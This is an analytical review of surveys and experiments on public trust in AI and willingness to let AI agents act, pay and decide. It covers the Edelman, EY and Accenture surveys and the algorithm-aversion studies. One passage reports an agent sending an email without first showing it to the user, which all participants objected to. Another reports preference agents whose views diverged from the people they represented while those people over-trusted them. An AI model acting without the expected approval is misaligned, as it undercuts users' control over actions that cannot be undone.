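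People in different countries may also use the same scale differently. If a nine-point scale counts the top four answers as trust, a person who habitually picks six instead of five is counted as trusting. One way to check for this is to see whether countries that report high trust in AI also report high trust in other things. Edelman (2026) asked how much people trusted companies based in their own country and companies based abroad. In China, 90% trusted domestic companies and 73% trusted foreign ones, compared with 60% and 44% in the United States. The difference between the two countries was about 30 points for both kinds of company, which is more than half of the 55-point gap in trust in AI. Different answering habits could explain that much of the AI gap, but so could a real difference in how much people trust institutions.

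In Brazil, however, 60% trusted domestic companies and 53% trusted foreign ones, close to the American figures. A general tendency to give high scores therefore can't explain why trust in AI was 35 points higher in Brazil than in the United States. Of Edelman's five countries, Brazil gives the best evidence of a difference specific to AI.

The word "AI" may also make people in different countries think of different products. Chinese respondents are probably thinking of Chinese chatbots, made by companies they already trust. Trust in technology companies fell three points worldwide in Edelman's latest annual survey but rose in China (Jones, 2026, *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*).

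### Whether trusting countries use AI and agents more

People in countries with more trust in AI generally use it more. Gillespie and colleagues found that 80% of people in emerging economies used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. For use at work, the figures were 72% and 49%. Across Edelman's five countries, the correlation between trust and weekly use at work is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

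That strong correlation between trust and use depends on one comparison, of China and Brazil with three rich Western countries. Chinese respondents trusted AI 20 points more than Brazilians but used it no more. Among Germany, Britain and the United States, trust varied by seven points and use by one. Anything else that separates the two groups, such as income per person, would correlate with use almost as strongly.

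The main figures on agents come from EY's survey of 23 markets, where 16% of respondents said they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the previous six months. One in ten said an agent had bought products for them, 11% said AI refilled and paid for their shopping carts, and 11% said it managed their finances. EY divided the markets into three groups. One group, the Pioneers, consists of India, mainland China, Brazil, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong and South Korea (*Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows*, 2026).

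| Group of markets | Used AI (%) | Used AI that acts alone (%) | Had significant AI training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pioneer | 94 | 24 | 36 |
| Transitional | 82 | 13 | 19 |
| Lagging | 77 | 11 | 15 |

This table does not show that positive feelings lead people to use agents. EY chose the Pioneers by giving equal weight to overall use, use of AI that acts alone, and a measure of sentiment, so this group would have scored well on agent use even if sentiment and agent use had been unrelated. Outside the Pioneers, agent use was only two points higher in Transitional markets than in Lagging ones.

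The reported percentages are doubtful too. In EY's survey, 9% of respondents said they had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi, which seems high given that robotaxis run in relatively few cities. Some people probably counted a car with driver assistance, and others may have answered carelessly. As with Pew's question about submarine licences, careless answers can greatly inflate the reported rate of a rare behaviour. If they are more common in some countries, they could also change the ranking.

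Of the country pairs, China and the United States best fit the idea that distrust holds people back from using AI. China leads by 55 points on trust and by 23 points on weekly use at work, and EY put China but not the United States among its Pioneers. However, part of the trust gap may come from differences in how people tend to answer surveys, and part of the use gap may come from a sample with too many managers.

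National concern about AI is a poor guide to its use. In both Brazil and the United States, 52% of people told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, yet 61% of Brazilian employees used AI weekly, compared with 37% of American employees. The two countries do differ in trust, and many Brazilians seem to worry about AI's growing role while being willing to rely on it. A company that avoided countries where polls show widespread worry would avoid Brazil despite its high use. South Korea is similar, as it is one of EY's Pioneers but also one of the most pessimistic countries about jobs.

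### Why the correlation cannot show that distrust slows adoption

Using AI may lead people to trust it. In the four countries where Edelman could make the comparison, people who said generative AI had greatly improved their understanding of complex ideas were 36 to 45 points more likely to trust AI than people who had noticed no effect. Early adoption by employers could therefore make a country more trusting. Trust could also come first, if people who already trust AI use it more and judge the results more favorably.

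Countries also differ in which products are available and in what languages. Meta has released Muse in some countries before others, and in spring 2026 Google's Gemini agent was available only in the US, so even a person in India who trusted AI completely could not have used it. In this case availability works against the expected link between trust and use, because the US is one of the most distrustful countries. Elsewhere availability may exaggerate the link, for example if employers in a trusting country are also quicker to provide AI tools.

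National averages also don't show whether the people who trust AI are the ones who use it. Suppose 80% of people in one country trust AI and 60% use it, while in another 30% trust it and 40% use it. Within each country, people who trust AI and people who don't could still use it at the same rate. Use might be higher in the first country only because its workforce is younger or more of its employers require AI.

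Comparing people within one country removes many of these problems. Edelman found that in the United States, 43% of those who trusted AI embraced its growing use, compared with 3% of those who distrusted it. It also found large gaps in Brazil, Germany and Britain. But trusting AI and embracing its use are both stated attitudes, and someone who dislikes AI will tend to answer both questions negatively whether or not she uses it.

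Edelman also asked people who used AI less than once a month why they did not use it more. In the United States, 43% of them said they did not trust the technology, as did 37% in Germany and 34% in Britain, but only 16% in Brazil and 5% in China. This is more direct evidence than any national correlation that distrust keeps some people away from AI. Respondents could give several reasons, though, and many said they had no need for AI, including 33% in the United States, 38% in Britain and 41% in Germany. Someone who gave both reasons would probably not start using AI just because they came to trust it.

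## Surveys about letting an agent act

Payment companies and consultancies have a commercial reason to find out how many people would give an agent their card number, which general questions about AI don't show. They have surveyed the public about it repeatedly since 2025. In nearly all of these surveys, far fewer people support letting an agent make a purchase than letting it help with one.

### From help to payment

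The consultancy Accenture ran the largest of them. Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to my AI agent*, reported answers from 25,590 people in 16 countries, who took the survey online in January. It covered three levels of delegation:

- 74% would tell an agent to carry out a specific task, such as returning a pair of shoes or renewing a subscription;
- 32% would let it choose what to buy within a budget, then check the choice before paying;
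- 9% would let it choose and pay on its own, within limits they had set.

So at least 23% of people would let an agent choose a product but not pay for it without their approval. The approval step is the main difference between the two, so most people willing to let an agent choose would not let it buy if that step were removed.

The drop from 74% to 32% is harder to interpret, because the task changes along with the level of autonomy. Returning shoes is a chore with little at stake. Accenture's example of the second level is choosing a family holiday for under $2,000, and of the third, buying groceries for up to $200 a week. If respondents had similar purchases in mind, fewer accepted the third level even though it put less money at risk, which suggests that autonomy itself puts people off.

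The type of purchase made less difference. About 12.5% would let an agent handle insurance, phone and utility contracts entirely alone, compared with 7% to 9% for groceries, snacks, clothes and travel. One interviewee in Hong Kong was happy to let an agent buy detergent, rice and even plane tickets, but wanted to choose the hotel room and airline seat personally.

Accenture's report opens with a different 74%, the share who would rather rely on their own AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them. This is compatible with the 9%, because respondents were comparing an agent with a friend. Someone who would let neither spend her money can still think the agent would do it better.

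### Other surveys and their sponsors

Two surveys commissioned by Visa, the card network, point to a drop in the same direction as Accenture's. In October 2026, the pollster Morning Consult asked more than 1,000 American adults about holiday shopping, and 65% said they would let AI assist them. In May, the Harris Poll had surveyed 2,065 Americans, and only 23% said they would trust generative AI to handle the payment (Visa, 2026). Money Talks News' *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season’s Secret Santa?* (2026) presents the two figures together, but the size of the drop is unreliable because different people answered different questions months apart.

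In the Harris survey, 61% said they would trust Visa to handle transactions by agents. Visa's strategy chief presented this as trust rising from 23% to 61% when Visa secures the payment (Forestell (2026), in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*). But the 23% comes from a question about a new technology, while the 61% comes from a question about a card company most Americans have known for decades. Someone could trust Visa to process a payment correctly and still not want an agent to choose what she buys.

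ACI Worldwide, which sells payment software, commissioned a YouGov survey of 2,080 British adults in June 2026. *Six in Ten UK Consumers Would Stop Using an AI Shopping Agent* reports that 50% trusted AI to find the best price and 43% trusted it to follow spending limits, but only 18% trusted it to act in their best financial interest and 15% trusted it to handle problems. Acting in a buyer's interest depends on whom the agent serves as well as how competent it is. Many Britons seem to think that an agent could find the best deal but might not choose it for them.

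Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports a survey of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, commissioned by the identity-verification company Sumsub. Of the respondents, 77% wanted to approve an agent's actions beforehand, and only about one in ten were fully comfortable with agents acting independently, including on financial decisions. The high trust in AI that Edelman found in mainland China evidently doesn't stop people from wanting approval steps, although respondents in Hong Kong and Taiwan may be warier.

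All four sponsors sell something that agents would make more valuable, and each survey produced a result that helps to sell it.

| Survey | Sponsor's business | Sample | Result that suits the sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wright and colleagues | Accenture advises brands and retailers on selling through agents | Online, recruitment not stated | People are more than twice as likely to trust a brand's or retailer's agent as an AI platform's |
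| Visa | Card payments, including those made by agents | Harris Poll's regular survey, matched to the census | 61% would trust Visa with agents' transactions |
| ACI Worldwide | Payment software for banks and merchants | Online, by YouGov, an opt-in panel | 20% would trust banks and other regulated payment firms to manage AI shopping, against 4% for technology companies |
| Blackbox | Sumsub verifies identities | Recruitment not stated | 78% would trust an agent more if it had a "Verified AI Agent" feature |

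The other three samples were probably opt-in too, and matching a sample to the census doesn't make it random. Blackbox classed only 24 of its 1,050 respondents as sceptics, so its sample probably included few people who reject agents outright.

Findings about whom people trust deserve the most doubt. Accenture found that people trusted retailers' agents far more than those of AI platforms, but in ACI's survey retailers and technology companies tied at 4%, and 59% of respondents trusted no organisation. Accenture's 9% is more credible, because a firm that advises retailers to prepare for agents would benefit from a higher number. This reasoning applies less to Visa's 23%, because Visa offers its own services as the way to close the gap.

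### How the wording changes the answer

Several polls about the 2026 holiday season seem to contradict one another. While 65% of Americans told Morning Consult that they would let AI assist their shopping, a Bank of America survey found that 72% did not plan to use AI for it (Sataua, 2026, in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*). Both could be right, since people can be willing to let AI help without planning to use it. Yet the National Retail Federation found that 59% of shoppers did plan to use AI over the Black Friday weekend (Bisaha, 2026, in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). That figure covers shoppers, not all Americans, but this difference may not explain the whole gap.

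Wording matters within a single survey too. Although 43% of ACI's respondents trusted AI to follow spending limits, only 19% trusted it to make everyday purchasing decisions by following rules they had set. A spending limit is also a rule, but a simple one, and the broader question mentions decisions. The payments company Checkout.com found more support in Britain by asking about routine shopping tasks, which 40% of respondents would let AI agents handle (*Research from Checkout.com reveals 40% of Brits would let AI agents handle routine shopping tasks*). By contrast, Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that three-quarters of online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent completing a purchase and paying autonomously, even if they could set limits in advance.

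The answer options strongly affect how many people say they would abandon an agent after a mistake. ACI found that 60% of Britons said they would stop using an AI agent after one mistake. When Blackbox asked what people would do if an agent made a costly error, such as booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date, only 14% said they would stop using it entirely.

Blackbox offered a middle option, and 55% chose it, saying they would keep the agent for tasks that didn't involve money. Adding those who would give it up entirely, 69% would stop letting the agent handle money, so the survey doesn't show that Chinese consumers are far more forgiving. This is about as bad as ACI's 60% for a company that sells a shopping agent, but much better for one whose agent also writes emails and plans trips, because most of its customers would stay.

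### Which tasks people would delegate

Academic researchers have asked about a wider range of tasks, without a payments company as sponsor. Between April and July, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026). They wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and each respondent rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area. The resulting 2,601 ratings let the researchers compare how the same person felt about different kinds of task.

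For the main question, respondents imagined an AI system that could do the whole task and rated how much of it they would hand over, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Overall, 16% of answers were "none" and 15% were "the entire amount".

| Area of life | Average (0–4) | "The entire amount" (%) | "None" (%) | Privacy concern (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1 | 10.4 | – |
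| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0 | 18.7 | 3.32 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0 | 31.8 | 3.32 |

Communication, such as translating or answering messages, came close behind travel at 2.37. People were divided over finance, with an above-average share at both extremes. A company could therefore find plenty of customers for a financial agent while a similar number of people refused to use it.

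To find out what predicted these answers, Wheeler and colleagues fitted a regression model, which estimates how the answer changes with one factor while the others stay the same. The method also allowed for the fact that nine answers from one person are not independent. Leaving out the factors that made no clear difference, the result was roughly:

desired automation = constant + 0.47 × trust in the agent + 0.20 × wanting AI to lead + 0.16 × having used AI for the task + 0.07 × expected savings − 0.08 × fear of a less fulfilling life

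For the same task, and with everything else in the model equal, a person who rates her trust in the agent at 4 out of 5 should want almost one step more automation than a person who rates it at 2 (2 × 0.47 = 0.94), for instance "a lot" instead of "a moderate amount". Trust had by far the largest coefficient of the attitudes measured.

Neither general attitude to AI nor political orientation had a clear independent association with the answers. This fits the earlier evidence that people's worry about AI in society poorly predicts their use of it. Trust in an agent for the task at hand seems to matter more than a person's opinion of AI in general.

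However, part of the strength of the trust result comes from the survey's design. Respondents rated their trust, their wish for AI to lead and the amount of automation they wanted within minutes of each other, and the three questions overlap. Someone who wants an agent to do an entire task is unlikely to say they distrust it. The survey also can't show whether trust makes people want to delegate or whether using AI for a task makes them trust it.

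### Why privacy concern dropped out

Privacy concern had almost no association with desired automation once the other factors in the full model were held constant. The coefficient was 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.036 to 0.043), so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. This is surprising, given how many Americans told Pew they worried about the security of their data.

One reason is that privacy concern varies with the task, and tasks differ in other ways. People worry about their data equally in mental health and finance, but they want little automation in mental health and considerably more in finance. Something else about mental health must put them off, such as wanting a human who understands them. The model compares answers within each area, so it doesn't count such differences between areas as effects of privacy concern.

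The other reason is that the model holds trust constant. Someone who fears that an agent will leak her bank details will probably trust it less, and so delegate less to it, but this appears in the model as an effect of trust rather than of privacy concern. The result shows that among people who trust an agent equally, those who worry more about their data want about as much automation as those who worry less, so it doesn't show that companies can ignore privacy.

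### What a sample of AI users leaves out

Wheeler and colleagues recruited respondents through their own networks and then through Prolific, an opt-in panel for paid research. They required prior experience with AI, and more than half of the respondents used chatbots at least daily. About 62% viewed AI positively overall.

In the Rutgers survey, 28% of American adults had never used a major AI tool. If distrust kept some of them away, this study excluded the people most affected by it. The study can show which tasks AI users would hand over, but not how many people avoid AI because they distrust it. Excluding non-users also makes any effect of general attitude harder to detect, because attitudes vary less in a sample with few hostile people.

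### Accepting agents for others

In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked separately whether people would accept an agent and whether they wanted one. They recruited 200 American adults through Prolific in April and described agents that respond to people's feelings and needs. One suggested a break to an overworked person at home, another raised the alarm when an elderly parent fell, a third gave directions in a hospital, and a fourth told a care team about a patient's distress. Each came in three versions: a chatbot, an autonomous robot and a robot controlled remotely by a person.

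Respondents rated each version on whether they would seek it out for themselves, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it. They supported the agents existing for others far more than they supported using them personally. The researchers call this a *support-adoption gap*.

Poor performance is unlikely to explain the low interest, because respondents were told to assume that the agent did the job at least as well as an average human. Lack of need is a better explanation, since a healthy person with no elderly parents has little reason to seek out a fall alarm. Mathur and colleagues caution that low interest doesn't necessarily mean rejection, and they consider the question about avoidance a more direct measure of rejection.

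Being glad that a product exists for people who want it mostly expresses tolerance, and survey questions about what people "would let" an agent do may partly measure the same tolerance. The difference between tolerating an agent and wanting to use one also matters for regulation, because someone who would never use an agent may still oppose a ban on it.

### What people ask for

The most common request is approval before the agent acts. Besides the 77% in Blackbox's survey, 70% of Britons told ACI that their willingness to use a shopping agent would be affected if it bought things without asking. Blackbox found that 47% wanted to approve every financial transaction by hand, which would use up much of the time an agent saves on small, frequent purchases.

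Direct questions probably exaggerate this demand. Wheeler and colleagues asked people who wanted at least some automation of a task to describe in their own words how the AI should do it. About 48% of the answers they could classify asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and 66% asked for help or collaboration, with some asking for both. Only 9% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule, such as one respondent who wanted an appointment-booking agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Some of the others may have assumed the AI would ask for approval, and some may want it only when a pollster brings it up.

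People also ask for limits. In Blackbox's survey, 44% would restrict agents to certain actions in apps they had chosen. Yet fewer than half of ACI's respondents trusted AI to follow a spending limit, and Forrester found most people uncomfortable with autonomous payment even with limits in place. A limit enforced by the bank or card network might reassure them more than one the agent is only told to follow, though neither survey tested this.

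People also want a way to stop the agent or undo its mistakes. Accenture lists an instant override and clear recourse among the protections that could speed up adoption, and 71% of Blackbox's respondents considered it important to be able to reach a human. These protections can partly replace approval in advance. Approval matters more for a non-refundable flight, where it is the buyer's only protection, than for a purchase she can return for a full refund.

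People agree less on who should pay for mistakes. ACI found that 54% of Britons would hold the company that built the agent accountable for refunds, while 9% named the retailer and 3% named banks or card issuers. In Blackbox's survey, which offered shared responsibility as an answer, 38% chose it, 28% named the AI company, 20% the user and 14% the platform where the transaction took place. Only 39% trusted existing rules to protect them if an agent made a mistake. People who don't know who would refund them have a practical reason to insist on approving an agent's actions, so clearer liability rules might reduce that demand more than a more accurate agent would.

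### Why these answers predict behaviour poorly

Few respondents have used the product they are judging. Even in EY's survey, which probably overstated use, only one person in ten reported that an agent had bought something for them. The rest have to imagine how often an agent would make mistakes, how long the mistakes would take to correct and how much time the agent would save. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits.

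Survey respondents can also say they want an agent without having to pay for one or set one up. In Wheeler and colleagues' study, people wanted more automation in travel than in any other area, but the median one-time payment they would make for it was $5, half the median across all areas. Nearly 29% of answers about one-time payments were $0. A traveller may want an agent to book her flights but not bother to set one up, because booking them herself takes only a few minutes.

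Today's surveys could also underestimate future use of agents, if adoption follows the same path as online banking. Michael Brown, Visa's principal economist in the United States, told USA Today that people were once "very hesitant to bank online" and now do it every day. But online banking is an example chosen because it succeeded, and people were also hesitant about many products that never caught on.

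Reluctance may also be a sound judgement about current agents. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that Visa tested 22 agents on shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the attempts ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. People who refuse to let such an agent pay may accept a better one next year, even if their attitude to AI hasn't changed.

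The ranking of the answers is more dependable than the percentages. An opt-in panel that is more comfortable with technology than the public will probably raise support for advice, choice and payment alike, so the finding that people most resist letting an agent pay should still hold. The percentages are poor forecasts, especially small ones like Accenture's 9%, which careless answers can easily inflate. Agent-placed orders were still scarce at the end of 2026. The payment company Stripe recorded only about $20 million worth from Black Friday to Cyber Monday (Landymore, 2026, in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*).

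## Experiments on errors, control and reliance

Experimenters can show people an agent's real mistakes and watch what they choose next, whereas survey respondents are usually asked to imagine how they would react. If the experimenters randomly select who sees the mistakes, any large difference between the two groups' later choices is probably an effect of seeing them.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the experiments behind the popular idea that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well past business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group practised on 15 students and learned how far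 off their own forecasts were. A second saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice.

Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. This was real delegation because the choice affected their pay and couldn't be reversed. The model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, and their own $1.38. Even so, people who had seen the model's errors chose it less often than people who had not.

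Two further experiments used a different task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. In another experiment, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. The table shows how much confidence fell, on a five-point scale, when people saw a forecaster's results. The last column compares people who saw both sets of forecasts with people who never saw the model's, and gives the largest gap consistent with the paper's test statistics.

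| Task and alternative to the model | Participants | Fall in confidence in the model | Fall in confidence in the human | Largest possible fall in share choosing the model (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, own forecasts | 361 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 41 |
| Airlines, own forecasts | 410 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 13 |
| Airlines, own forecasts (repeat) | 1,036 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16 |
| Students, a stranger's forecasts | 354 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 24 |

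Across the paper's five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had watched the model do better, and they still tended to reject it. The effect was weaker in the airline task, where the human forecasters' error was nearly twice the model's. In the first airline experiment, the effect among people who had watched the model beat them was small enough that it could have been due to chance. People may forgive more errors when an algorithm is clearly better than they are, but the two tasks also differed in who took part and how much they could earn.

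People's regard for their own judgement may explain part of the effect. Seeing forecasting errors hardly changed their confidence in their own forecasts, but it lowered their confidence in a stranger's. They were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. An AI agent that replaces a human travel agent might therefore meet less resistance than one that replaces the traveller's own judgement.

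### Letting people adjust the output

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether a little control would make people more willing to use an imperfect model. They told 288 people that a model's predictions of students' maths results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, 32% chose the model. When they could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule half of its forecasts, 73% did.

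People were more likely to use the model when they had some control over it, but the amount of control hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change it, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by 10 percentiles, 71% with 5 and 68% with only 2. People who could adjust the model also made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them relied on it. These experiments, like the earlier ones, measured real delegation for money, though the sums were small.

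A third experiment, with 818 people, came closer to testing whether control helps after errors. Participants used the model for ten forecasts, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, had a higher opinion of the model and were more likely to choose an algorithm again. Because they had this control before they saw the errors, the experiment shows that control can limit the damage from errors, but not that adding it afterwards would bring back people who had already stopped using the model.

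The jump from 32% to 76% may not be typical. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* reports a replication on two online platforms that only partly confirmed the benefit of control over the output, and describes problems in reproducing it. In the original paper, the gain in the second experiment was about half as large as in the first.

An approval step gives a different kind of control, because it lets a user stop a purchase but not necessarily change it. If the finding carries over to agents, a company could attract users with a fairly small control, such as a chance to change the delivery date before the agent pays. The company would then have a commercial reason to add controls whether or not they made the agent safer. Attracting users this way did no harm in these experiments, because the model performed better than the people using it.

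### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. In most of their experiments, participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

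If someone guesses that a man weighs 140 pounds, receives advice of 160 and settles on 150, they have moved 10 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
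| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's position in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Whether one person would find another attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, the researchers, on average, wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

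People in these three experiments kept the final decision, so the results measure reliance on advice, not delegation. Another experiment measured delegation by asking 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus in the airline task. They chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's 88% of the time and over their own 66% of the time.

Logg and colleagues point out that their finding of appreciation is compatible with the findings of aversion, because their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no forecasts also either preferred the model or were about evenly split. People seem fairly open to an algorithm they know little about, and less open once they have seen it make mistakes.

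People may follow an algorithm's advice without being willing to let an agent spend their money. Accepting an algorithm's estimate of a song's chart position doesn't commit anyone to a purchase, and Accenture found that willingness dropped sharply once an agent could pay. Experience with a task can also reduce reliance. Logg and colleagues tested 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source and made less accurate forecasts than the public when the advice came from an algorithm.

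### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found slight aversion to AI overall, with an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, about 58% of people judging a human would respond more favourably than the average person judging an AI system, compared with 50% if there were no aversion.

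Results vary widely around this average. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, the detailed online results of the same analysis, a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20 (strong aversion) to 0.78 (strong appreciation). Average aversion shrank from −0.42 in studies published from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 to 2023.

Average aversion was −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, when its autonomy was limited. This fits the survey finding that people object most when an agent can act without their approval. The comparison is weaker evidence than a single experiment that varied autonomy would be, because studies of highly autonomous systems may differ from the others in other ways. Transport had one of the most negative averages, at −0.80, but that figure comes from only seven results.

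Two other meta-analyses reached broadly similar conclusions. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain why studies disagree. According to MIT Sloan's summary, their analysis of more than 160 studies found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't need to be personalised. If so, people should be more willing to let an agent find the cheapest fare on fixed dates than plan a honeymoon.

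The three analyses probably share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the evidence also predates the agents that companies now sell. The latest studies in Zehnle and colleagues' analysis came out in 2023, when the AI in experiments mostly made forecasts, recommendations or diagnoses.

### How often an agent should ask

Newer experiments use agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 450 Americans through Prolific for *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*. Participants supplied real personal information, including facts they didn't want others in the conversation to know. An agent then spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives.

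In the experiment, the agent could use all of a person's information, only the parts the person was happy to share, or none. It asked for approval before every message, only when a second AI model detected sensitive information, or never. The researchers randomly assigned about 50 people to each of the nine combinations of these settings.

Access to personal information had the largest effect. Compared with full access, giving the agent no access lowered privacy concern by 2.07 points on the rating scale and raised trust by 0.97. Limiting it to the information people were happy to share raised trust by nearly as much, 0.88 points.

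Requiring more approvals did not increase trust. People who approved only the risky messages rated their privacy concern 0.79 points lower and their trust 0.49 points higher than people who approved every message. Personal information also had less effect on both ratings. People whose agent never asked for approval gave about the same ratings as people whose agent always asked.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a sense of control. People who approved only risky messages felt more in control than people who approved every message, possibly because constant requests are tiring. They were also somewhat better at noticing when the agent had revealed sensitive information (68% compared with 62%), but with at most 150 people in each group, this difference could easily be chance.

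This result qualifies the surveys in which many people said they wanted to approve everything. They may want that in advance and then dislike it in practice, so a company that removed some approval steps would not necessarily be ignoring public distrust. But participants in the experiment only gave ratings and never chose whether to delegate. Asking for approval only at risky moments also had no clear overall effect on how willing people said they were to use the agent.

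In the experiment, the detector missed 61 disclosures in 2,250 messages, and people who experienced a miss rated their trust 0.58 points lower than people who did not. The misses were not randomly assigned, so something else about those conversations may explain the difference.

### Regret after an agent acts

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run programs and send email. All the students had used chatbots, but few had much experience with agents. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

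| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students objected. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The researchers call this *delegation regret*, which means regretting what an agent did without permission even when it did the job well.

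Pochampally and colleagues argue that high stakes alone do not make people want an approval step. Submitting the wrong assignment could hurt a student's grade, yet trust in that task was about average. The agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before acting, whereas the email reached someone else and could not be unsent.

The students also rated the email as the least successful task, so poor work may explain some of the lost trust. It probably does not explain the demand for approval, because the schedule scored only 0.6 points higher than the email for success but 2.1 points lower on wanting the agent to ask first. The researchers acknowledge that the email differed from the other tasks in several ways, which a larger experiment would have to vary separately.

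These were also ratings rather than choices, because the researchers had assigned the tasks and the students had to delegate them. Despite the regret, no student said they would never use the agent, although nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks.

### Trust that goes too far

People can also trust an agent too much. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in Britain to build agents that would represent their views on household energy. Each person corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers with their own, and helped revise the description when the two differed. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

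Fell then put new questions to the people and their agents separately. Agreement between a person and their agent ranged from nearly perfect to almost none. Agents never gave a neutral answer, although people sometimes did. The agents' views were also much more alike than those of the people they represented. One question was about slowing the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person was against.

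Fell suggests that taking part in the design created too much trust. Participants had mostly seen the agent succeed, since they could fix its failures during the interview, and a flattering description can seem more personal than it is. The study cannot confirm this explanation because everyone took part in the design, leaving no comparison group. With so few participants, the result of 10 out of 12 is weak evidence about the public. Participants' views on unfamiliar energy questions may also have shifted between the interview and the test.

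Fell's participants only rated their agents, and the agents never changed a tariff or switched off an appliance. At the start, all of them preferred an agent that would act only with their permission, but some expected to allow it more independence as they came to trust it. If setting up an agent makes people overestimate how well it knows them, they could grant that independence too early.

### From one session to a national response

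Dietvorst and colleagues show that people who see an algorithm make errors are less willing to delegate to it a few minutes later. They did not test whether people return to the algorithm after a week, or whether its errors put people off other algorithms. Both questions matter because a widely reported failure can slow the release of agents only if its effect lasts, and can affect the whole industry only if people also avoid rival products.

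Reading about a failure in the news is different from seeing a bad forecast. Someone who reads about a robotaxi accident learns about rare and serious harm to strangers, often from a product she has never used, and may also hear the company's explanation and politicians' reactions. None of the participants in these experiments read such a report before deciding whether to delegate, and none had to say whether they supported regulation.

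A direct test would randomly assign people to read about an AI failure, a human failure of the same severity, or an unrelated story. Researchers would then offer everyone a paid task that they could delegate to a different company's agent, ask for their views on regulation, and repeat both measurements weeks later. Even that would miss much of what happens in a country after a real failure, when coverage may continue for months, people discuss the failure with friends, and the company may fix the fault or withdraw the product.

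### Low stakes and paid participants

These experiments could exaggerate people's reliance on AI, because participants risked at most a few dollars and had agreed to take part for money. Someone who lets a model set a $1 bonus might refuse to let an agent book a $900 flight. The students who used OpenClaw worked with made-up documents and a test email account, so a mistake could not have embarrassed them in front of a real professor.

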